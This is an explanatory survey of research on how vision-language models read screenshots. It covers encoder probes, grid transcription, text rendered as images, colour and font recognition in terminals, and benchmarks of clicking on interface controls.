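To find out where colour information is lost, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the vision encoders of the two 8B models. They used 8,000 labelled grids to train the probes to predict the colour at each position from the vectors in the encoder's last layer, before the merging step.

| Grid | InternVL3.5-8B probe | Qwen3-VL-8B probe |
|---|---|---|
| 20 by 20 | 100% (100%) | 75.1% (99.9%) |
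| 32 by 32 | 100% (100%) | 96.2% (100%) |
| 48 by 48 | 0% (98.8%) | 0% (72.3%) |
| 64 by 64 | 0% (69.3%) | 0% (54.8%) |

The probes recovered practically every cell of 32-by-32 grids from the encoders of models that could not copy a 9-by-9 grid. Huang and colleagues likewise found that patch vectors retain nearly all the binding information in a picture. Zhang and colleagues call the gap between what the encoder retains and what the model answers "digital agnosia", after the condition in which people can see an object but not recognise it.

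The later merging step is unlikely to be the cause on small grids. A merged vector in Qwen3-VL covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a 57-pixel cell is both wider and taller than that.

Differences between colours also suggest that detail is lost in the later stages. The probes detected white more easily than any other colour, but white was among the first colours the full models got wrong when a grid became too dense for them. The researchers suggest that models learn to ignore white because it is usually background in documents and interfaces.

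The encoders have limits of their own, which depend on how the cells line up with the patches. The image is 32 patches wide, so a 32-by-32 grid puts exactly one cell in each patch. On slightly larger or smaller grids, some cells straddle two patches, so a single vector has to represent two colours and probe accuracy falls. Accuracy peaks again at 48 by 48, where each two-by-two block of patches contains a three-by-three block of cells. Within a patch, the probe tends to recover the colour that fills the larger area.

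Alignment alone doesn't guarantee high accuracy. A 64-by-64 grid puts exactly four cells in each patch, yet the probes did worse on it than on some nearby misaligned sizes, such as 62 by 62. Every cell in the aligned grid touches the edge of its patch, while the misaligned grids have some cells that touch no patch edge. The probes recover those cells more easily, which raises the average accuracy.

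Terminal lines almost never line up with patches. When lines are 18 pixels apart and patches are 28 pixels tall, the alignment changes from row to row, so one row may sit mostly within a patch while the next is split between two. None of these studies tested it, but if the effect carries over to text, a model might read a row correctly and then misread it after the user scrolls by one line.

The encoders also had blind spots, places where accuracy was low whatever the size of the grid or the number of colours. Many existed before the developers connected the encoder to a language model. Training the two together improved accuracy overall and removed some blind spots, but left others.

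### Whether long answers explain the failures

The collapse in accuracy on the largest grids may partly reflect the length of the answer, so it is weak evidence about the models' vision. A 32-by-32 grid requires 1,024 numbers, which take up 2,047 tokens with their separators if each number and separator is one token. Zhang and colleagues capped answers at 2,048 tokens. When their program could not extract a complete grid from an answer, it scored every cell as wrong. This must be why GPT-5-mini's cell accuracy is 0 percent at that size, since even guessing would score about 33 percent.

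A 9-by-9 grid needs only 81 numbers, well within the cap. Language models can also copy much longer grids when they receive them as text. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 Mini, on applying a series of changes to a grid of about 250 cells. When there were no changes to apply, all six returned the original grid almost perfectly. However, the test conditions made copying easier. Each answer listed only the non-empty cells with their coordinates, so the model did not have to keep count along a row, and it could use up to 128,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together.

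*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) compares how well three models locate the filled cells of a grid when the cells are marked with text symbols and when they are plain squares. The models did far better with the symbols, by 34 to 54 points on the F1 score, which penalises both missed cells and false ones. Both versions were images, so the symbols went through the same vision encoder as the squares. Printing a text label inside each square restored most of the accuracy for Claude and Gemini, but not for ChatGPT. Terminals should benefit from this because they are mostly text, but a column of unlabelled status dots is closer to the squares.

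*Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026), a more recent paper, mainly tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model correctly transcribed every black-and-white grid, from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12. The grids had printed row and column numbers, which make it easier to keep track of position, and the model could reason before it answered. Even so, the result shows that failure on small grids is not a permanent feature of these models.

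The same model had trouble with larger drawings, in which lines joined numbered points on lattices of 7 by 7 to 10 by 10. Liu asked it to write a program that contained the list of connections and counted certain patterns in them. The program gave the right answer in 57 of 60 cases when the model received the connections as text, but in only 6 of 60 when it had to read them from the drawing. The program had to contain the same list either way, so the length of the output can't explain the difference.

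The model read 24 of these drawings once each and transcribed 13 without a mistake. In a separate analysis of single readings, it missed 38 of 1,384 horizontal lines but only 6 of 1,393 vertical ones. When Liu rotated the picture by 90 degrees, the model tended to miss the lines that had become horizontal. These are missed details, not binding errors, and they depend on how the image is presented. On 96 more drawings, Liu combined an upright reading with a reading of a rotated copy and checked close-up crops wherever the two disagreed. This method got 86 drawings exactly right, compared with 57 when both readings used the upright image.

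### Stating a location in numbers

Models have difficulty writing a location as text, even when an agent needs only two numbers to click. *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs* (2025) reports that models can locate items more accurately than their coordinates suggest, and that performance drops sharply when they must state coordinates explicitly. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) attributes such errors to training that never explicitly links positions in the image to coordinates, so models learn an unstable mapping between them.

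Some wrong clicks come from the software around the model. Claude gives coordinates for the shrunken image, and the developer has to scale them back up to the screen. If the developer assumes that a 1920-by-1080 screenshot was shrunk to 1568 pixels wide when it was really shrunk to 1456, a click correctly aimed at (1500, 900) will land 107 pixels too far left and 64 pixels too high, and 64 pixels is more than three terminal lines. *GUI-Primitives* (2026), a study of how models locate items in interfaces, lists an error of this kind that the researchers found and fixed.

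In *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Zheng and colleagues tested how UI-TARS 1.5, a computer-use model with 7 billion parameters, clicks in a very simple setting. Each image was 476 by 476 pixels, or 17 by 17 patches, and showed one coloured square on a plain grey background. The square filled exactly one patch, and the model was instructed to click on it. The test covered five colours in every position, for a total of 1,445 images.

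| Where the model clicked | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On the square | 413 | 28.6% |
| One patch too low | 837 | 57.9% |
| Two patches too low | 76 | 5.3% |
| Elsewhere | 119 | 8.2% |

The study's abstract gives the misclick rate as "approximately 50%", but the rate from these counts is 71.4 percent. A scaling mistake like the one described above is unlikely to have caused the misclicks, because in a square image it would move clicks sideways as well as down, and the error would grow with distance from the top-left corner.

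The screen held only one object, so the model could not have confused it with another. These are localisation errors because the clicks landed on empty background. In a list with rows 28 pixels apart, however, the same downward shift would put the click on the next item. An observer who saw only that click could not tell it from a binding error.

### Where the click goes wrong

Neo and colleagues used three methods to look for the source of the shift. The first, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to the vectors of earlier layers to show which digit the model would have written at each layer. The probability of the chosen digit rose sharply in the last two layers, whether or not the digit was right. A system that relied on the model's confidence to catch bad clicks would therefore miss many of them.

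The second method, activation patching, copies internal vectors from one run into another, as Assouel and colleagues did. The researchers used an image with a blue square at (154, 154) and another with the square at (238, 238), and measured whether each copied vector moved the first digit of the coordinates from 1 towards 2. In layers 21 to 25, the vector at a marker the model writes just before the coordinates had the strongest effect. In the last two layers, the vector at the opening bracket, directly before the first digit, had the strongest effect. This suggests that the model first stores the location at the marker and then reads it out as digits. The test covered only one pair of images and one digit.

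For the third method, they trained probes on the vectors at both of these points. Around layer 14, a probe could recover the true coordinates of the square with an average error of less than 10 pixels. A click counts as correct if it is within 14 pixels of the centre in each direction, so this estimate was usually good enough. Probes trained to predict where the model would click did worse, with average errors of 16 to 20 pixels. In the late layers, another probe predicted whether the model was about to click one patch too low with a balanced accuracy of 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

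The model therefore had a good estimate of the right location midway through its computation but still output the wrong one. Neo and colleagues suggest that a later step corrupts the estimate. They also suggest that the model may have learned to aim below whatever stands out, because menus and lists in real interfaces extend downwards. They did not test either idea or check whether the shift occurs on real screenshots.

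### What the probes leave open

In both the grid study and the clicking study, a model gave a wrong answer even though it contained the correct information. If this is common on real screens, sharper screenshots alone will not prevent such errors, because the model loses the information after it has taken in the image.

However, the probes had advantages that the models lacked. They had thousands of labelled examples in the grid study and over a thousand in the clicking study, while the models received only an instruction. Zhang and colleagues' probe also processes each position separately, so it never has to locate a position in the grid, which may be what the models are bad at. The result is therefore compatible with Schaumlöffel and colleagues' finding that precise positions are hard to read from an encoder's last layers.

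The evidence from inside models comes from small open ones shown pictures of plain colours. Outside researchers cannot probe GPT or Gemini models this way, so they can only infer the cause of those models' errors from the errors themselves. The findings may not apply to text, and whether a model can recognise a word and still fail to use it is a separate question.

At the scale of single characters, detail may be lost in the encoder itself. The probe on Qwen3-VL-8B already got more than a quarter of the colours wrong on a 48-by-48 grid, whose cells are about 11 pixels wide, slightly wider than a terminal character.

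## Reading terminals: text, columns and colour

No published benchmark appears to measure binding errors in terminal screenshots. Researchers have tested parts of the task separately, such as reading text from pixels, copying a grid of characters and naming the colour of a word. None of the image tests in this section used a screenshot of a working terminal, so any conclusions drawn from them about the service listing are inferences.

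### The same words as text and as pixels

A direct way to measure how much worse models do when they read text from an image is to ask them the same question twice, once as text and once as a picture of that text. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,500 questions and more than 30 models. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and two thirds came with a separate picture that the model saw in both versions.

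| Model | Correct from text | Correct from an image of the text | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9% | 61.6% | 0.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 81.9% | 80.3% | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 67.2% | 64.1% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.1% | 52.3% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% | 11.7 |
| NEO-9B-SFT | 59.5% | 28.5% | 31.0 |

NEO-9B-SFT is one of the "native" models without a separate encoder. The losses vary widely, and model size doesn't explain the variation. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a small open model, lost almost nothing, while GPT-5.2, which is much stronger on plain text, lost nearly 12 points.

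GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost 7.7 points on text in 9-point type and 9.2 points on text in a brush-style font, but almost nothing when the letters were large and plain. The usual look of a terminal seems to be less of a problem. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading, Not Thinking* that a monospaced font and inverted colours did little harm, whereas a handwriting font did far more.

Exam questions are easier to read than a terminal listing, because a model that misses one word can often guess it from the rest of the sentence, whereas nothing around "queue-8" reveals its last digit. These scores therefore probably understate the recognition errors a model would make on a terminal. They also don't measure binding, since few of the questions require matching a name to a value elsewhere in the text.

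### Why models answer worse from pixels

Researchers disagree about the cause of the loss. Liu and colleagues attribute it mainly to weak recognition. They had a separate text-recognition program, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, convert the images to text before Qwen3-VL-8B answered. The model's score rose from 52.3 to 56.0 percent, recovering a little over half of the loss. But the experiment can't show whether the score rose because the question was read more accurately or because the model received it as text.

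Sun and colleagues blame shortened reasoning instead. They tested seven models, and the largest losses came on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6 percent as text and 30.7 percent as images. Its responses averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images, so with images it was mostly stating a result without working it out.

The researchers then trained the model on its own worked solutions to the text problems, each paired with an image of the problem. They left the vision encoder unchanged. Accuracy on images rose to 92.7 percent, so the encoder must have been passing on enough information to solve nearly all the problems.

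Their analysis of 4,195 errors is less convincing. GPT-5.2 proposed the categories and human reviewers checked them. Calculation errors made up 11.1 percent of the errors on text and 16.7 percent of those on images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. Sun and colleagues conclude that images leave a model's knowledge and logic intact, but these shares don't show how often a model makes each kind of error. If a model makes twice as many errors on images and the share of factual errors stays the same, it makes twice as many factual errors.

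The two studies also got different results for GPT-5.2. The model lost 13 points on the VISTA-Bench questions that came without a picture, which appear to be drawn from the exam set MMLU, but only 1.4 points on MMLU in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Its plain-text scores also differed, at 83.2 and 92.3 percent respectively, so the choice of questions or the model's reasoning settings may explain some of the difference.

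### Recognising a value and failing to use it

A third explanation is that models recognise the text but fail to use it. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, tested this with 300 questions, each accompanied only by the passages needed to answer it. Each model answered from the original text, from an image of the text, and from its own transcript of the image with the image removed. Shi counted a question as recognised if the correct answer appeared word for word in a second, separate transcript. The "read–use gap" is then a simple difference, calculated only on recognised questions:

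gap = accuracy from the model's own transcript − accuracy from the image

With letters about 15 pixels tall, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised the answer to 84 percent of the questions. On those questions, it answered 70.8 percent correctly from the original text, 66.4 percent from its own transcript and 55.7 percent from the image, which leaves a gap of 10.7 points between transcript and image. Within the same model family, recognition rose from 62 percent in the 2B model to 88 percent in the 32B model, but the gap did not shrink with size, staying between about 11 and 14 points. On a smaller set of 90 questions, GPT-6.1 had a gap of 3.6 points, small enough to be chance, and Gemini 4 had none.

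One of Shi's control tests most resembles the service listing. Each image gave a password, a city and a pet for each of four people, mixed with four unrelated sentences. The values were random, so a model could not guess them from general knowledge. The questions were lookups, such as asking for Kate Clark's password. Shi kept the 182 questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B had transcribed both the name and the answer correctly. The model answered 98.4 percent of these correctly from its transcript and 83.0 percent from the image.

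That leaves about 31 wrong answers from the image. About 16 of these (52 percent) were binding errors, in which the model gave a value that belonged to another person or attribute. Binding errors therefore made up about 9 percent of the 182 answers. About 9 more of the wrong answers (29 percent) were recognition errors, in which the model slightly misspelled the right value even though it had spelled it correctly in a transcript. Rewording the questions did not change the gap, so the failure does not depend on the question repeating words from the image.

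The records were sentences, with each name close to its password, whereas a terminal puts blank space between a service and its status. But the rows of a terminal listing all have the same layout, which might help. The 9 percent is therefore evidence that a model can misbind text it has read correctly, but not an estimate of how often it would do so on a terminal.

Shi also applied the logit lens to Qwen3-VL-8B on the original questions. At the patches that showed the correct answer, the answer's words were equally detectable whether or not the model answered correctly. But at the point where the model writes its answer, the correct answer ranked among the five most likely words at some layer in 98 percent of successes and only 68 percent of failures. This fits the lookup by location that Assouel and colleagues described, though Shi did not test for position IDs.

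Timing may partly explain why a model answers better from its own transcript than from the image it has just transcribed. The model takes most of the information it uses from the image before the patch vectors reach a form that the logit lens can decode as words. A transcript, by contrast, supplies words from the first layer.

### How far the explanations conflict

Several of Shi's results suggest that shortened reasoning is not the whole explanation. When Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned freely before answering, its accuracy on recognised questions rose by only 3.0 points, which could be chance. When it transcribed the text first, accuracy rose by 7.6 points. Starting the answer with the model's own transcript also beat starting it with an equally long row of dots by 6.1 points, so extra length alone does not explain the benefit.

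Models trained to think before answering had little or no gap, but this may not support Sun and colleagues, because in nearly nine tenths of their reasoning these models copied out at least six consecutive words from the image. When Shi made two of them answer immediately by supplying an empty thought, the gap for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking rose from −1.5 to 11.2 points. Shi also replaced this model's usual reasoning with a transcript it had written without seeing the question, which recovered 71 percent of the benefit of thinking.

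Shi's experiments with edited reasoning are weaker evidence. Shortened reasoning still helped if it contained the model's answer, and stopped helping once Shi removed every mention of that answer. Shi concludes that thinking helps because it puts the answer into words. But the reasoning may also have produced the answer, and giving a model the answer will help however that answer was reached.

The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. An arithmetic problem requires intermediate steps, and a model that skips them will fail even if it has read every number. Shi's answers averaged fewer than three words and seldom needed a calculation. "What is the status of mailer?" is closer to Shi's questions, while "How many services are down, and is that more than yesterday?" is closer to an arithmetic problem. Both accounts predict that a model will do worse when it answers immediately.

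The two studies differ more sharply on whether it helps a model to copy out the text before answering in the same response. Shi found a gain of 5.0 points. Sun and colleagues found that most of their models did badly when they tried this, and InternVL3-8B scored 0 percent on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing should score about 25 percent. A score that low suggests the model stopped after copying the text, or gave its answer in a form the scoring program did not accept.

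### How large terminal text needs to be

The model needed larger text to answer questions from an image than to recognise the letters. Shi tested Qwen3-VL-8B on questions it could answer from text, enlarging the same images step by step. Recognition rose from 49 to 86 percent as the letters grew from 9 to 15 pixels, then levelled off. Accuracy in answering from the image was only 64 percent at 15 pixels and reached 81 percent at 24. All the images started with 6-pixel letters, so enlarging them increased the number of patches per letter without adding detail.

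Sharper images give better results. On real document pages at 144 dots per inch, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 3.0 points higher on questions about tables when it worked from the image than when it worked from its own transcript. It scored 4.9 points lower from the image at 72 dots per inch and 12.0 points lower at 48. If the text on those pages was 10-point, the letters were about 20, 10 and 7 pixels tall. A terminal with 18-pixel lines is between the two larger sizes, so the gap for this model might be small at full size. If a 3840-by-2160 screenshot of that terminal is shrunk to 1456 pixels wide, the lines are only about 7 pixels tall, which matches the smallest size.

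Resolution seemed to matter less in an older benchmark, *ReadBench* (2025), by Clavié and Brand, which tested models on text rendered as images. Shi reports that scores on multi-page inputs hardly changed between 72 and 300 pixels per inch, and attributes this to the models already being able to recognise the text at the lower setting. If so, *ReadBench* tested a range in which most letters were legible, and its result does not extend to a heavily shrunken desktop.

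### Keeping characters in their columns

A model can read every character and still get their positions wrong. Levental compared text symbols with plain squares, reporting scores for each model, on 15 grids of 15 by 15 cells with 11 to 42 percent of the cells filled. The symbols were a monospaced "#" for a filled cell and a full stop for an empty one, and the squares had no gridlines. The models had to copy out each grid without tools.

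The table gives the share of all cells that each model got right, with the F1 score for filled cells in brackets.

| Model | Characters | Filled squares |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.6% (83.4%) | 66.9% (29.6%) |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.3% (84.0%) | 65.9% (39.2%) |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 83.9% (62.8%) | 73.3% (28.7%) |

The results for squares are even worse than they look. An average grid had 60 filled cells out of 225, so a model that labelled every cell empty would get about 73 percent right. Gemini only matched that figure, and the other two models scored below it.

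The models failed in different ways. Claude reported about 45 filled cells per grid instead of 60 and put many of them in the wrong place. ChatGPT reported far too many on dense grids and often wrote rows of 16 or 17 characters, which pushes later cells into the wrong columns. On most of the denser grids, Gemini wrote the same L-shaped pattern regardless of the image. The F1 score does not distinguish between these failures, although a shifted row is the closest to a binding error and Gemini's patterns are invented.

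Even when the grids used characters, Claude and ChatGPT got about 20 cells wrong per grid, and Gemini's F1 score on the five densest grids fell to between 11 and 46 percent. Levental ran each condition once, through the companies' websites, which may alter images before the model receives them. A second run with Gemini gave worse results than the published one.

Terminal text may not get the full benefit that characters gave in Levental's grids. In those grids, a full stop marked every empty cell, so the model had something to recognise at each position. In a terminal, the space between a service name and its status is blank, so the model may have to rely there on the weaker ability that the squares tested. Faint lines between the rows might not help much, since gridlines raised Claude's F1 score on squares by only three points.

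### When the model receives the terminal as text

Giving a model text instead of pixels removes recognition errors, but the model may still misjudge how characters line up across rows. In an informal trial, a programmer let Claude play Dwarf Fortress and the simpler Angband, two games that draw their maps with characters, using the terminal's text instead of screenshots. In Angband, Claude could not tell which characters were above or below one another, walked into walls and lost track of its own position. Numbered rows and a tool that gave coordinates helped only if Claude asked for coordinates after every move.

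Text reaches a language model as one long sequence, so a character directly below another on the screen may arrive dozens of tokens later. In an image, the two are adjacent. This was one person's trial with Claude models up to Opus 4.1, and later models may do better.

In the trial, the program that captured the terminal dropped colours by default, but Dwarf Fortress uses colour to mark the selected menu item. Claude wrote that it had selected items when it had not. After the programmer added colour codes to the text, Claude could follow the menus, but the codes made the map even harder to read.

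A service listing is easier than a game map because each name is on the same line as its status, so a model that reads the text in order reads them together. Vertical alignment matters when a cell is blank. If the mailer has no entry under "last restart", the next value along can look as though it belongs there. Text therefore probably makes a model less likely to take a value from the wrong row, but no less likely to assign one to the wrong column.

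A model's own transcript has the same weakness and can also lose the spacing. Several models scored zero on a programming benchmark when Sun and colleagues had them transcribe the image and then solve the problem from their transcript. The researchers suspect that transcription removed indentation and alignment. A transcript of a terminal could likewise contain every word but lose the columns.

### Colour and weight

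Terminals also use colour and bold type to carry meaning. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 250 images, each showing one piece of text in a single style. For each image, the models answered four multiple-choice questions, on the text's font, size, style and colour. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 percent.

Thirteen of the models named the colour correctly in 89 to 100 percent of the images. The other two, Pixtral-12B and GLM-4.5V, were close to chance on all four questions, which suggests a general problem with the test format rather than with colour. Style (regular, bold, italic or both) was far harder to identify. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 33.6 percent. The models tended to answer "regular" whatever the text looked like.

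Zhou and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a model can read colour from a single patch, but to recognise bold it has to compare the thickness of the strokes with what is usual for that typeface. Training on 3,000 synthetic examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on size from 44.4 to 66.4 percent, but its score on style stayed at 27.6 percent. The comparison might be easier on a real terminal, because a bold line usually has regular lines above and below it, while the images in their study contained no such reference.

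*FontBench* (Benson, 2026), a newer test, gives more favourable results. It showed models cropped text on a white background and asked for six attributes, including weight but not colour. (Zhou and colleagues use the same name for a different benchmark.) GPT-6 Astra got all six right in 40.1 percent of cases, or 83.2 percent when Benson ignored the font's name. If the second figure counts only cases where the other five attributes were all right, Astra judged the weight correctly at least 83.2 percent of the time. This could reflect real progress since the earlier test, or an easier set of images, because a model that always answers "regular" does well if most of the samples are regular.

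Neither test measures whether a model can tell which word carries the attribute. Each image has one style throughout, so a model can answer "red" or "bold" without attaching the feature to a particular word. The near-perfect colour scores show that colour recognition is rarely the problem, but not that a model would match the red to the mailer. Zhou and colleagues leave images with mixed fonts to future work.

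A word's meaning can also override its appearance. Zhou and colleagues ran another font benchmark in which some of the text spelled out the name of a different font, and every Qwen model's accuracy fell to chance on those images. None of these studies ran the same test with colour, but the same mistake could easily occur in terminals, where "failed" is so often red that a model may name the colour from the word's meaning. Printing "failed" in green on some of the images would show whether the model uses the displayed colour.

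### Back to the service listing

These results make different predictions about a model that receives a screenshot of the listing.

| Wrong answer | Kind of error | Closest evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives mailer's "failed" to backup, though it can copy the listing | Binding | Shi's records of four people | Sentences, not columns |
| Reads queue-8 as queue-3 | Recognition | Small type in the tests by Liu and colleagues; near-miss spellings in Shi's records | Exam questions and random values, not service names |
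| Pairs every status correctly but miscounts the failures | Reasoning | Short answers in the tests by Sun and colleagues | Mostly arithmetic problems |
| Moves an unlabelled status dot to the next row | Binding | Levental's filled squares | Scores combine several kinds of error |
| Overlooks that one line is bold | Recognition | Style questions by Zhou and colleagues | No regular text nearby for comparison |
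| Sees the red word but names the wrong service | Binding | None of the colour tests | Nobody tested it |

A model may easily find a single red "failed" among green words, since Campbell and colleagues' models always found the lone green circle in a similar task. The model would still have to follow the line back to the name, and that step has not been tested directly.

A listing would also hide many binding errors, because most rows have the same status. Suppose that 3 of 20 services have failed, and that when asked for the status of one service, a model takes it from another row chosen at random 9 percent of the time. That rate comes from Shi's records and is used here only as an illustration. Because most rows show "running", the model would give the wrong status for a running service only about 1.4 percent of the time, but for a failed service about 8 percent of the time. Across all 20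 services, it would score almost 98 percent while missing about one failure in twelve.

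## Finding the right control in a crowded interface

An agent that has read a screen correctly still has to put the pointer on the right control. Researchers call this step grounding, and they usually test it with one screenshot and one instruction at a time. A click counts as correct if it lands inside a box around the right control. If a model returns a box instead of a point, *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes the centre of that box as the click.

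This scoring counts every miss the same. Suppose a toolbar shows Open, Save, Print, Share and Close in that order, and the instruction is to click the button to the right of Save. A model that clicks Open may have attached "right of Save" to the wrong neighbour, which is a binding error. If it clicks Close, it may have misread "Share" as "Save", which is a recognition error. A click in the blank strip under Print is a localisation error. If the instruction is only "make a paper copy" and the model doesn't work out that it should click Print, that is a reasoning error. A scaling mistake in the surrounding software can also move a correct click to any of these places.

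### ScreenSpot-Pro

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues) tests grounding in professional software, where screens are large and controls are small. Its 1,581 instructions cover three operating systems and 23 programs, including AutoCAD, Photoshop and Excel. The software list on its website adds up to 977 text targets and 604 icons. The average target covers 0.07 percent of the screen, equivalent to a square about 38 pixels wide on a 1920-by-1080 display.

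Scores have risen quickly. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that end-to-end models scored below 65 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* now reports 92.7 percent for the model of the same name, and *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 93.2 percent for that model. *MHVF* (2026) collects scores that other studies reported for smaller models and for methods that crop the screenshot.

| Model and method | ScreenSpot-Pro score | Source of the figure |
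|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, no tools | 92.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 with step-by-step cropping | 87.9% | *MHVF* |
| Claude Fable 5, no tools | 87.3% | OpenAI |
| KV-Ground-8B with a method called DART | 80.9% | *MHVF* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | 76.9% | OpenAI |
| GroundAnything | 76.0% | *GroundAnything* |

These figures come from different prompts and setups, so differences of a few points mean little. GPT-6 Astra still misses about 115 of the 1,581 targets, but OpenAI published only the total, so the misses can't be sorted by cause.

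Tests on older models suggest some of the causes. Lost detail was a major one for Phi-Ground, a family of small grounding models from Microsoft. When Zhang and colleagues raised the maximum number of crops per screenshot from 6 to 15, a Phi-Ground model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 14.6 to 27.7 percent. On ScreenSpot-V2, an easier benchmark of ordinary phone, desktop and web screens, no score rose by more than 1.5 points.

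Some misses happen because the model fails to identify which control the instruction calls for. The Phi-Ground report calls this step spatial planning and separates it from localisation, which is giving the right coordinates. In one set-up, a larger model such as GPT-4o first wrote a detailed description of the target's function, position and appearance, and a Phi-Ground model then supplied the coordinates. The best ScreenSpot-Pro score was 55.0 percent with the description and 43.2 percent without it, so the description removed about a fifth of the misses. This is only a rough estimate of the share due to planning, because the larger model could also describe the wrong control.

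A target's position on the screen also affects accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that several sets of web screenshots used for training had almost no buttons on the right. Spreading targets more evenly in their own web data raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score from 31.5 to 33.1 percent. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) maps "blind zones", areas of the screen where a model is less reliable. Qwen3-VL-8B scored lower on ScreenSpot-Pro inside these zones for every type of element, platform and application. This suggests a localisation problem, since confusion between similar controls should depend more on nearby controls than on the area of the screen.

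Zooming in on part of the screen often helps. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) reports that one such method raised Qwen2.5-VL from 27.3 to 52.5 percent and Qwen3-VL from 54.8 to 68.7 percent. But zooming in both enlarges the target and removes its neighbours, so the gain could come from fewer recognition errors, fewer binding errors or both.

### Two candidates on one screen

Most grounding benchmarks mark only the right answer, so they can't show whether a model chose a particular wrong one. *GUI-Primitives* also marks a second candidate. It contains 994 instructions in 497 pairs. The two instructions in a pair share a screenshot and a landmark but use different relations, so each candidate is the right answer once. In one pair, the model has to click the icon to the right of a "break debugger" icon for one instruction and the icon to the left of it for the other. A model that always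 clicks the most eye-catching item can get at most one of the two right.

The benchmark covers seven relations, with 142 instructions for each. Of the 994 instructions, 290 use real screenshots from an earlier benchmark of desktop software, and 704 use artificial screens that a program drew. Containment and occlusion appear only on the artificial screens, because real screenshots rarely come with records of which item contains or covers another.

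The researchers tested 19 models and queried the proprietary ones in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 31.3 percent of its clicks on the target. GPT-5 scored 26.5 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23.9 percent, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B was close behind at 22.0 percent. The best models found the right position in a list 80 to 83 percent of the time and did far worse on everything else.

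To check whether these scores mean that models can't tell left from right, the researchers sorted all 18,886 answers by where the click landed. The table combines all 19 models. The last column counts only clicks on one of the two candidates, and the middle columns omit the few answers without a readable coordinate.

| Relation | Hit the target | Hit the other candidate | Hit neither | Target's share of candidate clicks |
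|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above or below | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 90.4% |
| Left or right | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 90.3% |
| Nearest or farthest | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Position in a list | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% | 82.0% |
| Same row or same column | 4.7% | 1.7% | 92.5% | 72.8% |
| Fully visible or partly hidden | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% | 55.4% |
| Inside or outside a panel | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% | 54.8% |

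Overall, about 84 percent of the clicks hit neither candidate and only 3 percent hit the wrong one. For direction and distance, clicks that hit a candidate usually hit the right one, and most failures were clicks that hit neither.

The results for containment and occlusion are much closer to 50 percent, and neither differs from it by a statistically significant amount. One artificial screen had two Reset buttons, one fully visible and one partly behind a dialog box. All four models in that example clicked the partly hidden button under both instructions. This may be the clearest case of misbinding in the study, because the buttons shared a name and differed in whether they were covered. But the models may instead have ignored the instruction and clicked the more unusual button.

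The row and column result matters most for terminals and settings pages, where a value belongs to the name on the same line, but it is also the least certain result. The target's share falls from 72.8 to 52.9 percent if clicks near a candidate also count, and the researchers decline to interpret either figure.

### The human comparison

The best model scored 32.4 percent on a human-checked subset of 185 items, compared with a human score of 96.9 percent. But the people had an easier task, because the five annotators only chose between the two candidate boxes. Their score is the share of items on which the majority chose correctly. Guessing would score about 50 percent on this task, while a model clicking at random on the whole screen would almost always miss.

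A fairer comparison counts only the clicks that landed on a candidate. On the same subset, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the right candidate in 60 of 62 such cases (96.8 percent) and GPT-5 in 54 of 57 (94.7 percent). This probably favours the models, because it leaves out the two-thirds of items on which they clicked neither candidate, and those may be harder. When the researchers marked both candidates on the screenshots of the human-checked items, GPT-5 chose correctly 87 percent of the time.

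### Near-zero scores on real screenshots

In *GUI-Primitives*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 together clicked the target in 64 of 580 answers on real screenshots, or about 11 percent. Another six clicks landed on a wrong candidate. The other 17 models together hit only about 48 targets in 4,930 attempts, or 1 percent. The paper describes accuracy on real screenshots as "essentially zero for every model on every primitive", but its own click counts contradict this for the two strongest models.

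The table behind the claim covers seven models and leaves out GPT-5 and Opus. For three of the seven, its figures also don't match the full benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 is listed as hitting 36.3 percent of targets on artificial screens and none on real ones. Those rates would give it 25.7 percent over all 994 items, but its score on the full benchmark is 23.9 percent. The figures fit the human-checked subset of 196 items if 61 of those items were real screenshots. Haiku's zero on real screens would then come from 61 attempts instead of 290.

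Even 11 percent is low enough that the coordinates are worth checking. The median target covers 0.05 percent of the image on the real screenshots, compared with 1.3 percent on the artificial ones, so small size must explain some of the misses. But ScreenSpot-Pro's targets are nearly as small. On ordinary instructions from the benchmark that supplied the real screenshots, Phi-Ground scored 27.2 percent and the method in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* scored 44.7 percent.

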